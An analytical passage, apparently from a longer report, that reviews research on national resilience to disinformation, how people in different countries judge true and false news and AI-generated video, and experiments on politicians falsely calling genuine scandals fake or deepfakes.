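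The United States and Hungary are only ten places apart on the index, but the conditions for handling a disputed recording would be very different in each. American newsrooms that reject a president's claim are numerous and rich, and their main difficulty is that many of his supporters do not believe them. Under Orbán, Hungary had independent newsrooms that much of the audience trusted, but they were few and a state office was investigating them. An average of five indicators cannot distinguish between these two problems, which call for different remedies.

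### Ranking countries by resilience

Humprecht and colleagues measured the seven conditions in their theory for 18 Western democracies, the same set Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini had used in a well-known comparison of media systems. They took trust in the news, social media use and the biggest outlet's audience share from Reuters Institute surveys, and polarisation from V-Dem's experts. They used election results and an analysis of leaders' speeches as proxies for populism, public television's market share and funding for the strength of public broadcasting, and the number of internet users for the size of the advertising market.

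They averaged the measures for each condition and converted each average into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the sample mean. They reversed the sign where necessary so that a higher score always meant more resilience. Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands scored high on most conditions, while Spain, Italy, Greece and the United States scored low.

Next they grouped the countries by cluster analysis, which starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They stopped at three groups because further merging would have combined very different countries. The most resilient group contains Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain form a polarised group with more populism, heavier use of social media for news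 and lower trust. France was in the sample but appears in none of the published groups.

The United States is alone in the third group. It combines a huge advertising market and weak public broadcasting with a fragmented audience, high polarisation, frequent populist rhetoric and low trust in the news. Humprecht and colleagues judged it the most vulnerable country they studied, and warned that findings about disinformation there may not apply to other Western countries. That warning matters for research on distrust campaigns because many of the experiments use American participants.

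Finally, a regression estimated how much each of the seven conditions contributed to reported exposure when the others stayed fixed. Exposure was measured as the share of people who said that in the past week they had come across "stories that are completely made-up for political or commercial reasons". Together the conditions explained 83 per cent of the variation between countries. Higher trust, lighter social media use and a smaller market each went with less reported exposure. The results for polarisation and shared audiences were the opposite of what was expected, with less polarised countries appearing to have slightly more exposure, but neither result was statistically significant.

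When Humprecht and colleagues replaced the survey answers with V-Dem's expert ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, the same conditions explained 40 per cent of the variation, and only populism and social media use were significant predictors. Trust, one of the strongest predictors of the survey answers, was no longer significant. The apparent protection from trust therefore depends on measuring exposure through public surveys rather than expert ratings.

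The effects of the seven conditions are also hard to separate, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on others. In a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind several measures, a single factor accounted for half of the variation in all seven. If the Nordic countries have high trust, calm politics and strong public broadcasters, a sample of 18 countries gives little basis for deciding which of these protects them. Market size is harder still to assess because the United States is the only very large market in the sample, so any other peculiarity of that country could look like an effect of size.

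### Adding captured media

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) tests the framework on countries where governments had weakened democratic institutions. The study drops the United States and Canada and adds Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, for a total of 20 countries, all European. Without the United States, market size was no longer significantly associated with exposure, which supports the suspicion that the earlier result depended on that one country. Trust in the news also stopped being significant once the four new countries were added.

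On the original seven conditions, Czechia, Poland and Slovakia ranked in the third quarter and Hungary in the last. Peißker and colleagues doubted that these rankings meant much, since high trust in news raised Poland's score while its government was taking over the state broadcaster. They therefore added an index of media capture, built from the five V-Dem media questions, and an index of civil society, which combines the freedom and activity of independent associations with the scale of pro-democracy protest.

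| | Capture index, 2019 (higher means less capture) | Trust in news overall, 2018 | Trust in the news people use, 2018 | Reported exposure to made-up stories, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 0.80 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Czechia | 0.64 | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| Poland | 0.32 | 48% | 55% | 28% |
| Hungary | 0.10 | 29% | 52% | 42% |

The framework averages the two trust figures, which is why Hungary scores slightly higher than Slovakia on trust. The average hides the fact that Hungarians were 23 points more likely to trust the news they used than the news in general. That gap could come from viewers of an independent channel who rightly distrusted the rest, or from viewers of a government channel who distrusted the independent ones. The survey does not link each person's trust to the outlet they watched, so it cannot distinguish these two groups.

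With the new indices, Hungary fell to last place among the 20. Poland and Czechia also lost ground, and Slovakia stayed in the middle. The countries now formed five groups:

- Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, with high resilience on most conditions.
- Belgium and Switzerland, which resemble the first group except that their audiences share fewer outlets, probably because they have no single common language.
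- Britain, France and Germany, which differ from the first group mainly in the size of their markets.
- Czechia, Greece, Italy, Slovakia and Spain, the polarised countries.
- Hungary and Poland, which have much more media capture and weaker civil society than the polarised countries.

Some of the inputs are uncertain. When Peißker and colleagues switched to a different database of populist votes, the share for Czechia in 2018 rose from 20 to 48 per cent and Poland's fell from 46 to 38, evidently because the databases disagree about which parties are populist. Slovakia also has the same value, 0.221, on three civil society measures where the other countries score between 1.55 and 3.97. That looks like a copying error, and if it went into the calculation, Slovakia's civil society is stronger than the ranking implies. Hungary's last place is more certain because it does badly on capture, civil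 society, populism and polarisation.

### Does trust in captured media mean more exposure?

The study's most important claim for distrust campaigns concerns the combination of trust and capture. Peißker and colleagues conclude that high media trust together with high media capture goes with more exposure to disinformation. Their regression includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of trust vary with the degree of capture. The coefficient is −0.302 for trust and +0.365 for the interaction, so the effect of trust is:

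slope of trust = −0.302 + 0.365 × capture index

Despite its name, the capture index is higher where media are freer. In a country one standard deviation above the average, the slope of reported exposure on trust is −0.302 + 0.365 = +0.063, which is close to zero. In a country one standard deviation below the average, where capture is greater, the slope is −0.302 − 0.365 = −0.667, so more trust goes with less reported exposure. The regression therefore points against the study's conclusion, because this negative relationship appears where capture is worst.

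Adding the capture index's own coefficient, −0.589, gives the predicted exposure for four kinds of country, in standard deviations relative to a country that is average on every condition.

| | Freer media (one standard deviation above average) | More captured media (one standard deviation below average) |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | −0.53 | −0.08 |
| Low trust | −0.65 | +1.26 |

Among countries where people trust the media, those with captured media report more exposure than those with free media, as Peißker and colleagues expected. But reported exposure is by far the highest in countries where people distrust captured media. The raw numbers for Hungary and Poland fit this pattern. Both had captured media, but reported exposure was 28 per cent in Poland, where people trusted the media, and 42 per cent in Hungary, where they did not.

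The mistake probably comes from the direction of the scales. The study's correlation table labels the outcome "resilience", but the regression table labels it exposure, and the signs make sense only if it is exposure. If the outcome were resilience, the negative slope would mean that trust in captured media reduces resilience, but the correlation table would also show strong public broadcasting and light social media use reducing it, contrary to the framework's assumptions.

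Sampling error is unlikely to explain the negative slope. The slope's standard error depends on the correlation between the two coefficients' errors, which the study does not report, but it cannot exceed the sum of their standard errors, 0.123 + 0.144 = 0.267. At that maximum, the slope would still be 2.5 standard errors from zero, enough for statistical significance even with so few countries.

The regression also calls for caution because it fits ten predictors to only 20 countries. It explains 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.950), but in a sample that small, ten columns of random numbers would explain about 53 per cent on average (10 divided by 19, one less than the number of countries). Adjusted R², which corrects for this, is still 0.894, so the model does capture real differences. The separate coefficients are much less certain because the predictors overlap. Capture and civil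 society, for example, have a correlation of 0.70. The result at the captured end also probably depends heavily on Hungary and Poland, and one unusual year in either could change it.

### What reported exposure measures

Neither the published conclusion nor the corrected slope settles whether trust in captured media is dangerous, because the outcome measures only the disinformation people noticed. Humprecht and colleagues point out that people who believe a false story will not report seeing one. Poles who trusted a captured broadcaster may have seen as much disinformation as Hungarians but recognised less of it. In that case, the negative slope would be a sign of the danger that Peißker and colleagues describe.

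A distrust campaign distorts the figure in the opposite direction. Suppose a minister convinces a third of the country that genuine footage of police violence is AI-generated. Those people now believe they have seen a completely made-up story, and they can honestly report this in the survey. Reported exposure rises even though nobody circulated a fake. A country full of fabricated content that everyone believes could therefore score better than one where the press is accurate but politicians constantly call it fake.

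The question also measures exposure but not the damage done, such as whether people believed the story, changed their vote, gave up on the news or stopped trusting a court. Expert ratings of disinformation spread by a country's own government and parties don't depend on people noticing that a story is false, but they leave out anonymous accounts and foreign campaigns.

### Why these rankings cannot isolate the effect of AI

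Almost all the data behind the two resilience studies date from 2018 and 2019, before voice cloning and video generation became cheap. The studies cover made-up stories of every kind. Hungary's last place therefore reflects its capacity at the time to resist party newspapers and rumours on Facebook, and the studies provide no direct evidence about recordings whose authenticity people can no longer judge by looking. The structural argument may well apply to such recordings too, since free newsrooms are useful against both, but that is an inference.

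The countries have changed too. Slovakia was the most resilient of the four newcomers on data up to 2020. Its government has since abolished the licence fee and, in 2024, replaced the public broadcaster that Slovaks had considered their most objective news source with a new one. After the 2023 election, Poland's new government took back control of the state broadcaster from the previous ruling party's allies. Argentina fell from 29th to 98th on the RSF index in four years. A ranking based on old figures may therefore class a country's media as free when they are now captured, or the reverse.

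Current data alone would not solve this, because isolating AI's effect requires before-and-after comparisons across different kinds of country. With 20 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a moderate difference in AI's effect would be easy to miss. Testing whether that effect depends on trust and capture together would require many more countries.

Following one country over time also makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Trust in Hungarian news fell from 22 to 17 per cent between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while AI-generated political videos were spreading widely. But in the same period a pro-government group bought *Blikk*, the country's most popular newspaper, Radio Free Europe closed its Hungarian service after the United States cut its funding, and an unusually bitter election campaign began. Any of these could have reduced trust. Hungary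 also came last in structural resilience, yet its voters removed the government that had used the AI-generated videos most.

Both studies also leave out the countries where verifiers have the least freedom. Hungary, at the bottom of the resilience ranking, ranks above 106 other countries in the RSF index, and neither study includes any country in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Humprecht and colleagues expected countries with little media freedom or with internet censorship to need additional indicators. The difference between Finland and Hungary is therefore a poor basis for estimating what happens in Niger or Russia, where the authorities can prevent an honest verdict from appearing.

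## How people in different countries judge true and false content

Rankings of press freedom and resilience cover a country's newsrooms, laws and markets, but they do not measure how well people there judge what they see. Researchers have tested this in many countries, mostly with headlines and short written claims. The results are easy to misread, because someone who rejects everything will also reject every falsehood. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a study of AI-manipulated video, an automated detector called FIRE labelled every clip as fake, so it caught all the fakes but could not tell them from genuine footage.

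Discernment is the gap between how often people accept true content and how often they accept false content. General scepticism, a tendency to doubt both alike, lowers both rates and may leave the gap unchanged. A distrust campaign can succeed by raising general scepticism, even if discernment stays the same.

### The OECD's Truth Quest survey

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) gave the same test to 40,765 people in 21 countries in January and February 2024. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The survey covered 14 European countries, five in the Americas, Japan and Australia, but no African country and none where the state controls most of the press. A polling company recruited about 2,000 people in each country from volunteer panels, with quotas for age, gender, region, education and income.

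Each participant saw 28 short claims laid out like social media posts and marked each one true or false. The claims concerned health, the environment and international affairs. Most of the 66 claims in the pool came from fact-checking databases, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 12. The researchers left out claims about the surveyed countries and about widely known or controversial subjects such as Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Every post carried the same "News" label in place of an outlet's name.

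Participants were right 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Finland scored highest, at 66 per cent, and Brazil lowest, at 54. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news*, Britain and Norway were also among the top countries, while Switzerland came third from last, ahead of Colombia and Brazil. Across all countries, participants recognised 61 per cent of false claims but 56 per cent of true ones.

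The overall score rewards suspicion, because most of the claims were false. Lesher and colleagues sorted them into six types: true claims, satire, deliberate disinformation, propaganda, falsehoods that people spread in good faith, and facts in a misleading context. The average of the six scores is:

(56 + 71 + 64 + 58 + 54 + 56) ÷ 6 = 59.8

This matches the overall 60 per cent, so about one claim in six appears to have been true. With that mix, someone who marked every claim false would score 83 per cent, 17 points more than the average Finn.

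The mix of true and false claims affects how countries compare. Japan scored about 62 per cent overall, but Japanese participants recognised only 51 per cent of true claims, the lowest share in the survey. If true and false claims counted equally, Japan would score about 58 per cent and drop from above the international average to slightly below it, while Finland would still do well, at about 62 per cent. Americans recognised the largest share of true claims, 63 per cent, but finished in the bottom third overall.

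The same problem affects the survey's finding about trust. People who trusted news on social media "a lot" scored 54 per cent, and those who trusted it "not too much" or "not at all" scored 62. The difference between the extremes was 14 points in Britain but only about 3 in Brazil and Colombia, where such trust is common. People who distrust social media may be better judges. They may also score higher because they tend to mark more posts false, and the test consisted mainly of false claims designed to look like social media posts. Separate scores for true and false claims at each level of trust would show which explanation is right.

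### Why Switzerland scored low

Swiss participants recognised only 55 per cent of the disinformation, level with France in last place, and 50 per cent of the facts presented in a misleading context. They scored this low even though Switzerland has conditions that should protect it. Humprecht and colleagues placed it in their most resilient group, and it has a strong public broadcaster. Swissinfo reports that only 37 per cent of Swiss people get news from social media, compared with 51 per cent of Brazilians and 61 per cent of Colombians. Frequent referendums also give Swiss voters practice at weighing opposing claims.

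Finland's lead of about eight points over Switzerland amounts to only about two more correct answers out of 28. Edda Humprecht, who led the original resilience study, told Swissinfo that the differences between countries should not be overemphasised. She also said that subject knowledge matters and that earlier studies had found fairly weak health literacy in Switzerland. She and Daniel Vogler, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich, criticised the lack of information about which claims participants saw. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether some claims were harder for people in one country than in another.

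Truth Quest also removed most of the help that strong media provide. A good national newsroom mainly checks claims about its own country, and people can recognise its name, but the test left out claims about the surveyed countries and showed no outlet names on the posts. It therefore measured how people judge unfamiliar claims on their own, which people who rely on a good broadcaster may rarely need to do.

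Individual skill and structural resilience are different, although Finland, Norway and Britain did well on both the Truth Quest test and the resilience ranking, and the United States did poorly on both. If a Swiss minister called genuine footage fake, a viewer with a low Truth Quest score could still check what the public broadcaster reported. No study has compared the two kinds of protection in a real dispute, but Switzerland's low score alone is weak evidence that it is vulnerable.

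### AI-written claims and AI labels

Participants found GPT-4's claims easier to judge than human ones.

| | Human-written | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims recognised as true | 56% | 63% |
| Disinformation recognised as false | 64% | 74% |

Lesher and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced common patterns that made its falsehoods easier to spot, and that its safety restrictions may have made them milder. The result depends on only 12 claims, and the model's claims were no easier to judge on international affairs, where participants were right about them 53 per cent of the time. All the pictures in the test came from human photographers or artists. The survey therefore doesn't measure how people judge AI-generated recordings or text from current models.

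A small experiment at the end of the test is more relevant to false claims that real content is fake. The last claim each participant saw was true and written by a human, but labelled "Text generated by artificial intelligence". On average, the label made almost no difference, with participants accepting 55 per cent of the labelled claims and 56 per cent of true claims overall. But 59 per cent of those who expected AI to improve their lives accepted the labelled claim, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. In Finland, the best-scoring country, the figures were 69 and 48 per cent.

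Lesher and colleagues attribute this split to the label, because people who liked AI and people who disliked it had similar overall scores. But people who are optimistic about AI may also be readier to believe claims in general, and the overall scores cannot rule this out. Comparing the two groups on unlabelled true claims would settle this. The label was also much milder than a politician's denial, because it only gave a source and did not involve an accusation of lying. Still, the result suggests that calling something AI-made could shift the judgements of different groups within a country in different directions without changing the national average.

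### Do people doubt true news too much?

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 67 publications, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), people in the raw data rated true stories 0.60 on average and false stories 0.36. The difference between these ratings, 0.24, measures discernment. People underrated true stories by 0.40 and overrated false ones by 0.36, so they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news.

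The formal analysis, which accounts for differences between studies, also showed large discernment (1.12 standard deviations) and a small lean towards doubt (0.32). In every country, people on average rated true news as more accurate than false news. Among participants whose individual answers were available, about 80 per cent could tell true news from false to some degree, and 59 per cent leaned towards doubt.

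People distinguished true from false stories about equally well whether or not the stories suited their politics, but they were more sceptical of both true and false stories that favoured the other side. The lean towards doubt was 0.58 for those stories. For welcome stories it was −0.20, a slight tendency to believe too much that was not statistically significant. A politician who denies a genuine recording therefore has supporters who are already inclined to doubt it. Doubt was also higher for headlines with an image (about 0.45) than for plain headlines (0.23), although these figures come from different studies.

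Most of these studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites. Three American studies instead collected headlines as soon as outlets published them and had participants rate them shortly afterwards. These participants were worse at telling true from false than those in the other studies, and they erred towards belief. Fact-checkers may tend to choose stories that already look dubious, which would make the usual tests easier. Disputed recordings are usually new when someone denies them, so fresh headlines may be a better comparison. The results for fresh headlines give less reason to think that people are too sceptical by default.

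The pooled evidence also reflects where researchers work. Europe supplied 54 per cent of the participants, the United States 34 per cent, Asia 6 per cent and Africa 2 per cent. Pfänder and Altay found lower discernment outside the United States, but no clear difference in scepticism. Because so few participants came from Africa and Asia, the pooled averages are weak evidence about the places where verifiers have least freedom.

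### Repeated deepfakes in eight countries

Most of the evidence from Asia comes from separate studies. *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a claim more readily when it has been encountered before, because familiar claims are easier to process. According to Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025), the 8,070 participants saw viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. In the Kardashian deepfake, she appears to say that she manipulates people online for money.

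In all eight countries, people who had already seen a deepfake were more likely to believe it than people seeing it for the first time. The link was stronger among those who relied on social media for news, and higher cognitive ability did not reduce this difference.

Ahmed and colleagues did not choose which participants had already seen a video, so they cannot show that repetition caused the belief. People who spend hours on social media are more likely to have seen a viral fake, and may also trust what they find there more. Experiments that repeat randomly chosen claims have found the same effect with other kinds of content, so repetition plausibly increases belief in fake videos too. If so, an unchallenged fake gains credibility as it spreads, and correcting it late means undoing more belief.

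Times Higher Education reports that Singaporeans were the least likely to be deceived by fake videos, followed by the Vietnamese and Filipinos. This ranking does not follow press freedom, since Vietnam is a one-party state that controls its press. It also covers only belief in fakes, so without genuine videos for comparison, it is unclear whether Singaporeans are more discerning or more sceptical of video in general.

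### Russia: average skill, selective use

The political scientist Anton Shirikov studied how people judge true and false stories in Russia, where the state dominates the news. Across four surveys, more than 60,000 Russians judged 74 headlines. *Filtering the News* (Shirikov, 2024) describes an online quiz from the summer of 2020 that used 50 headlines. Some were neutral, some repeated the themes of state propaganda, and some came from independent outlets critical of the Kremlin. Respondents believed 55 per cent of the true stories and 33 per cent of the false ones. In similar studies in the United States and 16 other countries, people believed 57 to 60 per cent of the true stories and 30 to 32 per cent of the false ones.

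Russians were about as good at telling true from false as people elsewhere, despite their long experience of propaganda. They were less accurate when politics was involved. Supporters of Vladimir Putin believed 41 per cent of false propaganda stories, while his critics believed 31 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of supporters believed a true story that Putin had signed a law shielding him from prosecution for life. The two groups did about equally well on neutral stories.

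People who relied on state media were also less accurate than those who followed independent outlets, by about 7 points for viewers of state television in 2020. State television may not have caused this gap, because people who already support the government may choose to watch it. People who followed both state and independent media were not especially accurate either. When one side publishes many of the falsehoods, following both also means seeing more of them.

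Shirikov then changed the outlet named beside some stories while keeping the text the same. Putin's supporters were more likely to believe a story when he attributed it to a state outlet. In early 2022 he asked respondents to explain their answers, and many relied on the outlet's reputation. Those who did so believed more pro-Kremlin falsehoods, because the outlets they trusted were state media. One respondent, shown an implausible headline, asked of the state news agency, "Did TASS really publish this?"

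Checking could mislead people too. Respondents who looked for confirmation elsewhere believed false stories more often, because state outlets repeat one another and a search finds many copies of the same claim. Kuzina and Popov, in *Countering Fake Information Tactics and Factors for Fact-Checking in Russia*, found that half of Russian internet users had come across false information, and that 58 per cent of those had checked some of it. Some of those checks probably ended at another state outlet, so the share is less reassuring than it would be in a country with independent newsrooms. A government can also publish imitation fact-checks, a tactic that researchers have tested in an experiment in Russia.

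### The shortcuts Russians used to judge television news

*Harnessing Distrust* (Alyukov, 2023) found that Russians apply their distrust of state media selectively. Alyukov ran eight focus groups with 56 participants, in St Petersburg in 2016 and Moscow in 2017. Each group watched the same three reports from Channel One, the most-watched Russian channel, about the protests in Kyiv and the war in eastern Ukraine. He then coded 2,192 statements for the mental shortcuts people used and the knowledge they drew on.

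Alyukov found three main shortcuts people used to judge reports. With the authority shortcut, people believed a report because it came from the state or from journalists who seemed professional. One participant argued that the government was responsible for what state channels broadcast. With the authenticity shortcut, people believed a report because it showed ordinary people with no obvious political motive, or violence and emotion that seemed hard to stage. With the persuasive-intent shortcut, people rejected a report because they noticed repetition, loaded words or dramatic music and concluded that someone was trying to change their minds.

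Persuasive intent was the most common of the three, as might be expected from a distrustful audience. Participants supported their judgements with personal experience, such as their own wages or a relative in Ukraine, and with popular wisdom, such as the saying that the truth is always in the middle. Relying on either made them less likely to accept a report on the channel's authority. One man dismissed the official unemployment rate of 2 to 3 per cent because it did not match what he saw around him.

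But personal experience also made viewers more likely to use the authenticity shortcut, and so to believe particular reports. Channel One presented the people of eastern Ukraine as ordinary citizens with everyday worries, in contrast to scheming politicians in Kyiv. Viewers who despised politics recognised themselves in these people. One participant who complained of low pay found a report on protesters credible because the protesters also wanted higher pay. His distrust of politicians and the media made him more receptive to the state's story.

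Participants also interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. After watching a report showing survivors of shelling, a critic of the government said that it was "too emotional" and that the makers wanted viewers to cry. A government supporter thought the emotions were real and the people sincere. Neither had independent information about the footage, and each used a reasonable-sounding rule to reach the conclusion that fitted his politics.

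Other participants reached no conclusion. Alyukov classed 26 as mainly apathetic, 16 as supporters of the government and 5 as opponents. One came from Kharkiv in Ukraine and often visited relatives there, which gave her unusually good access to accounts that contradicted Russian television. The contradictions left her unable to decide. "I don't know what the truth is, and what propaganda is anymore," she said. A campaign that only needs people to withhold judgement would have succeeded with her, even though she believed nothing false.

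The study explains how people reasoned, but with only 56 participants it cannot show how common each kind of reasoning is among Russians. The two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.68 where 1 is perfect agreement. The findings fit a separate survey by Shirikov, in which 58 per cent of Putin's supporters said that Channel One was not independent of the authorities. Of those, 89 per cent still thought its coverage mostly accurate.

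Some people trust footage because the emotion in it seems real. AI makes this riskier because convincing emotion is now much easier to fake. People who learn this can no longer rely on emotion to recognize genuine recordings either, and may instead judge them by their own politics or the channel's reputation.

### How people judge AI-generated video

Few surveys have compared countries on AI-generated video. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) covered 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, who judged images, audio and text. They were right less than half the time on images and slightly more often on audio and text. In February 2026 the polling firm Kantar showed 16 real or AI-made images and videos to 3,000 people in the United States, Britain and Brazil, in a test commissioned by Veriff (2026), a company that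 sells identity verification. According to a VentureBeat article that Veriff sponsored, respondents often accepted fake videos and rejected real ones. Veriff benefits if people think they cannot spot fakes, but the result is broadly consistent with academic work.

Studies that report results for both real and fake items allow a rough comparison between video and text. *Reality Perception Gap* had 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judge 22 clips.

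| What people judged | Genuine or true items accepted | Fake or false items accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims in 21 countries (Lesher and colleagues, 2024) | 56% | 39% | 17 |
| Headlines in Russia (Shirikov, 2020 survey) | 55% | 33% | 22 |
| Video of people speaking (Shykula and colleagues, 2026) | 76% | 47% | 29 |
| Real and AI-manipulated video (*Reality Perception Gap*, 2026) | 67% | 56% | 11 |

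Viewers accepted video more readily than readers accepted text, whether or not the content was genuine. This fits Rini's view that people treat recordings as closer to direct sight than to testimony, and it suggests that trust in video has further to fall. The samples differ too much for a firm conclusion, since the video studies relied heavily on students and the text studies used broader groups.

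Shykula and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they also tested viewers on two older collections of deepfakes. Viewers caught 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in the older collections and 52.6 per cent of the newer ones, but recognised genuine clips about equally well in all three. Better fakes reduced discernment without making viewers more suspicious of real footage. Suspicion may grow later, as people learn they have been fooled, but a single session cannot show that.

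### What self-reports and one-off tests miss

Asking people how well they judge content is a poor substitute for testing them. In Truth Quest, confident people scored 61 per cent and unconfident people 60. Americans under 35 scored 53 per cent and those over 45 scored 61, although confidence generally falls with age. The head of a state polling agency said that one in two Russians admit they cannot distinguish reliable from false information (The Moscow Times, *Half of Russians Can't Tell Fake News, Real News Apart*), but Shirikov's quizzes suggest that Russians are about average at telling them apart. Their answers may reflect modesty or distrust of the media more than ability.

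Self-reports are also less reliable where honesty is risky. Alyukov cites experiments that let people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it directly. These experiments showed little sign that Russians were hiding their views of Putin in 2015, but showed that a significant share hid their views about the war after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. His focus groups and Shirikov's main quizzes took place before the invasion. Researchers repeating them now would struggle to separate what people believe from what they think is safe to say.

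Tests of skill avoid some of these problems, but their results depend heavily on the items chosen. In the 2019 version of Shirikov's quiz, respondents accepted about half of the false stories, far more than in 2020. The 2019 quiz contained few false stories, and many people found two of them plausible. Results for video also vary. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers recognised 79 per cent of clips that a model had animated from a still image, the easiest kind in their study. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study caught only a quarter of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from still images.

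A test also prompts people to think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling, and usually makes them choose between true and false. Alyukov's participant from Kharkiv would have had to guess in such a test. Liang and colleagues let reviewers answer "uncertain", but the reviewers did so in only 5.8 per cent of their judgements on AI-generated clips. However, these reviewers had the job of deciding, while a citizen watching disputed footage of a shooting can put off deciding.

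A single test also cannot show whether doubt carries over from one dispute to the next. In *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, Choi (2026) used two rounds of an online experiment to study how difficulty in judging one fake celebrity story, in text or video, affects people's confidence and their response to later fakes. None of the cross-country tests described here followed the same people in this way, so they cannot show whether a campaign of repeated denials makes people worse at telling true from false or only slower to believe anything.

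## Experiments on fakes and false claims of fakery in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Russia

Quizzes measure how well people judge content, but not how a denial affects listeners. To measure that, researchers need to choose at random who hears a denial, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the denial. Teams have done this with false claims of fakery in the United States and Germany. A project in the United States and the Netherlands tested fabricated videos, and an experiment in Russia tested messages that imitate fact-checks.

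### False denials in the United States

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most participants (11,820) read about the remark, and 3,467 watched a video of it. Two politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and all four were out of office so that the experiments would not influence votes.

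Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In four of the five experiments, the politician either stayed silent or claimed that the story was misinformation. If the scandal was on video, the politician called the clip a deepfake.

Some of these claims used informational uncertainty, casting doubt on everything, as Dastis did over Catalonia. Others used oppositional rallying, blaming enemies, as Fouts did over his recordings. The uncertainty wording also drew on Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "We are living in a fake news era." Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work mainly on people in the political middle, by making them doubt the story, and rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party, by appealing to loyalty.

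The experiments measured support by asking participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more support a politician had after claiming misinformation than after staying silent. The text figures combine four experiments.

| Strategy | Scandal in text | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
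|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Oppositional rallying | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized, and a single statement produced one here. In February 2021, 44 per cent of those who read about a scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a claim of misinformation.

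Rallying raised support by 0.28 among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. The uncertainty strategy worked no better on independents than on the politician's own party. Simon, Altay and Mercier expect a denial to succeed mainly through party loyalty and existing trust in the politician. Loyalty seems to have helped in these experiments, but it cannot explain why support also rose among opponents.

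It is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the story. In one of the November 2022 experiments, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who read no response, 44 per cent believed the politician had, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a claim of misinformation. Three other experiments used a vaguer question about belief and found no clear change, although support for the politician still rose. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who calls a story fake may also look strong, or seem to share voters' suspicion of the mainstream media. A denial could then help the politician even among people who suspect it is false.

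### Is the claim of fakery better than an ordinary lie?

In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the latter difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore did not show that claiming misinformation helps a liar more than a plain denial does. Plain denials may work better now that people know about fakes, but the experiment could not test that.

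Neither strategy lowered trust in the media compared with silence. Only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no claim said they trusted the media, so trust may have been too low to fall much further. Each participant also saw the claim only once or twice, and Schiff and colleagues leave open whether repeated claims would lower trust. In the October 2021 experiment, trust in the media was lower after the claim of misinformation (by 0.12 standard deviations) and after the plain denial (by 0.09) than after the apology. The apology may have caused these differences by raising trust, since a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was right.

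In one experiment, in spring 2021, the gain in support disappeared when a fact-check rejected the politician's claim. But the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 and barely distinguishable from zero, so the result is weak evidence that fact-checks work.

Schiff and colleagues also cropped news banners from the videos so that participants would respond to the politician and not to the outlet. Their results therefore show the effect of a denial when people have no familiar newsroom to rely on. Where most people follow a respected broadcaster, the same denial might help the politician less, especially if the broadcaster stood by its report.

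The scandals were fairly mild, and the response followed the story immediately. Schiff and colleagues warn that this timing may exaggerate the effect, since real rebuttals often come later. But a sitting politician with loyal media allies could repeat the claim for weeks.

### Whether the video result still holds

The near-absence of an effect on video was reassuring in 2022, because it meant a politician caught on camera usually could not escape by calling the footage a deepfake. The exception was oppositional rallying, which failed against video in February 2021 but succeeded in November 2022.

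Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations. Deepfakes had become more familiar, with the share of participants who had never heard of them falling from 22 to 8 per cent. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it recruited people through a different survey company. They cannot tell from their data which of these mattered.

Some of the difference between text and video may come from the wording. The politician only had to deny a text story, but had to respond to a video by claiming that someone had manufactured a deepfake, which is a bolder and perhaps less believable accusation.

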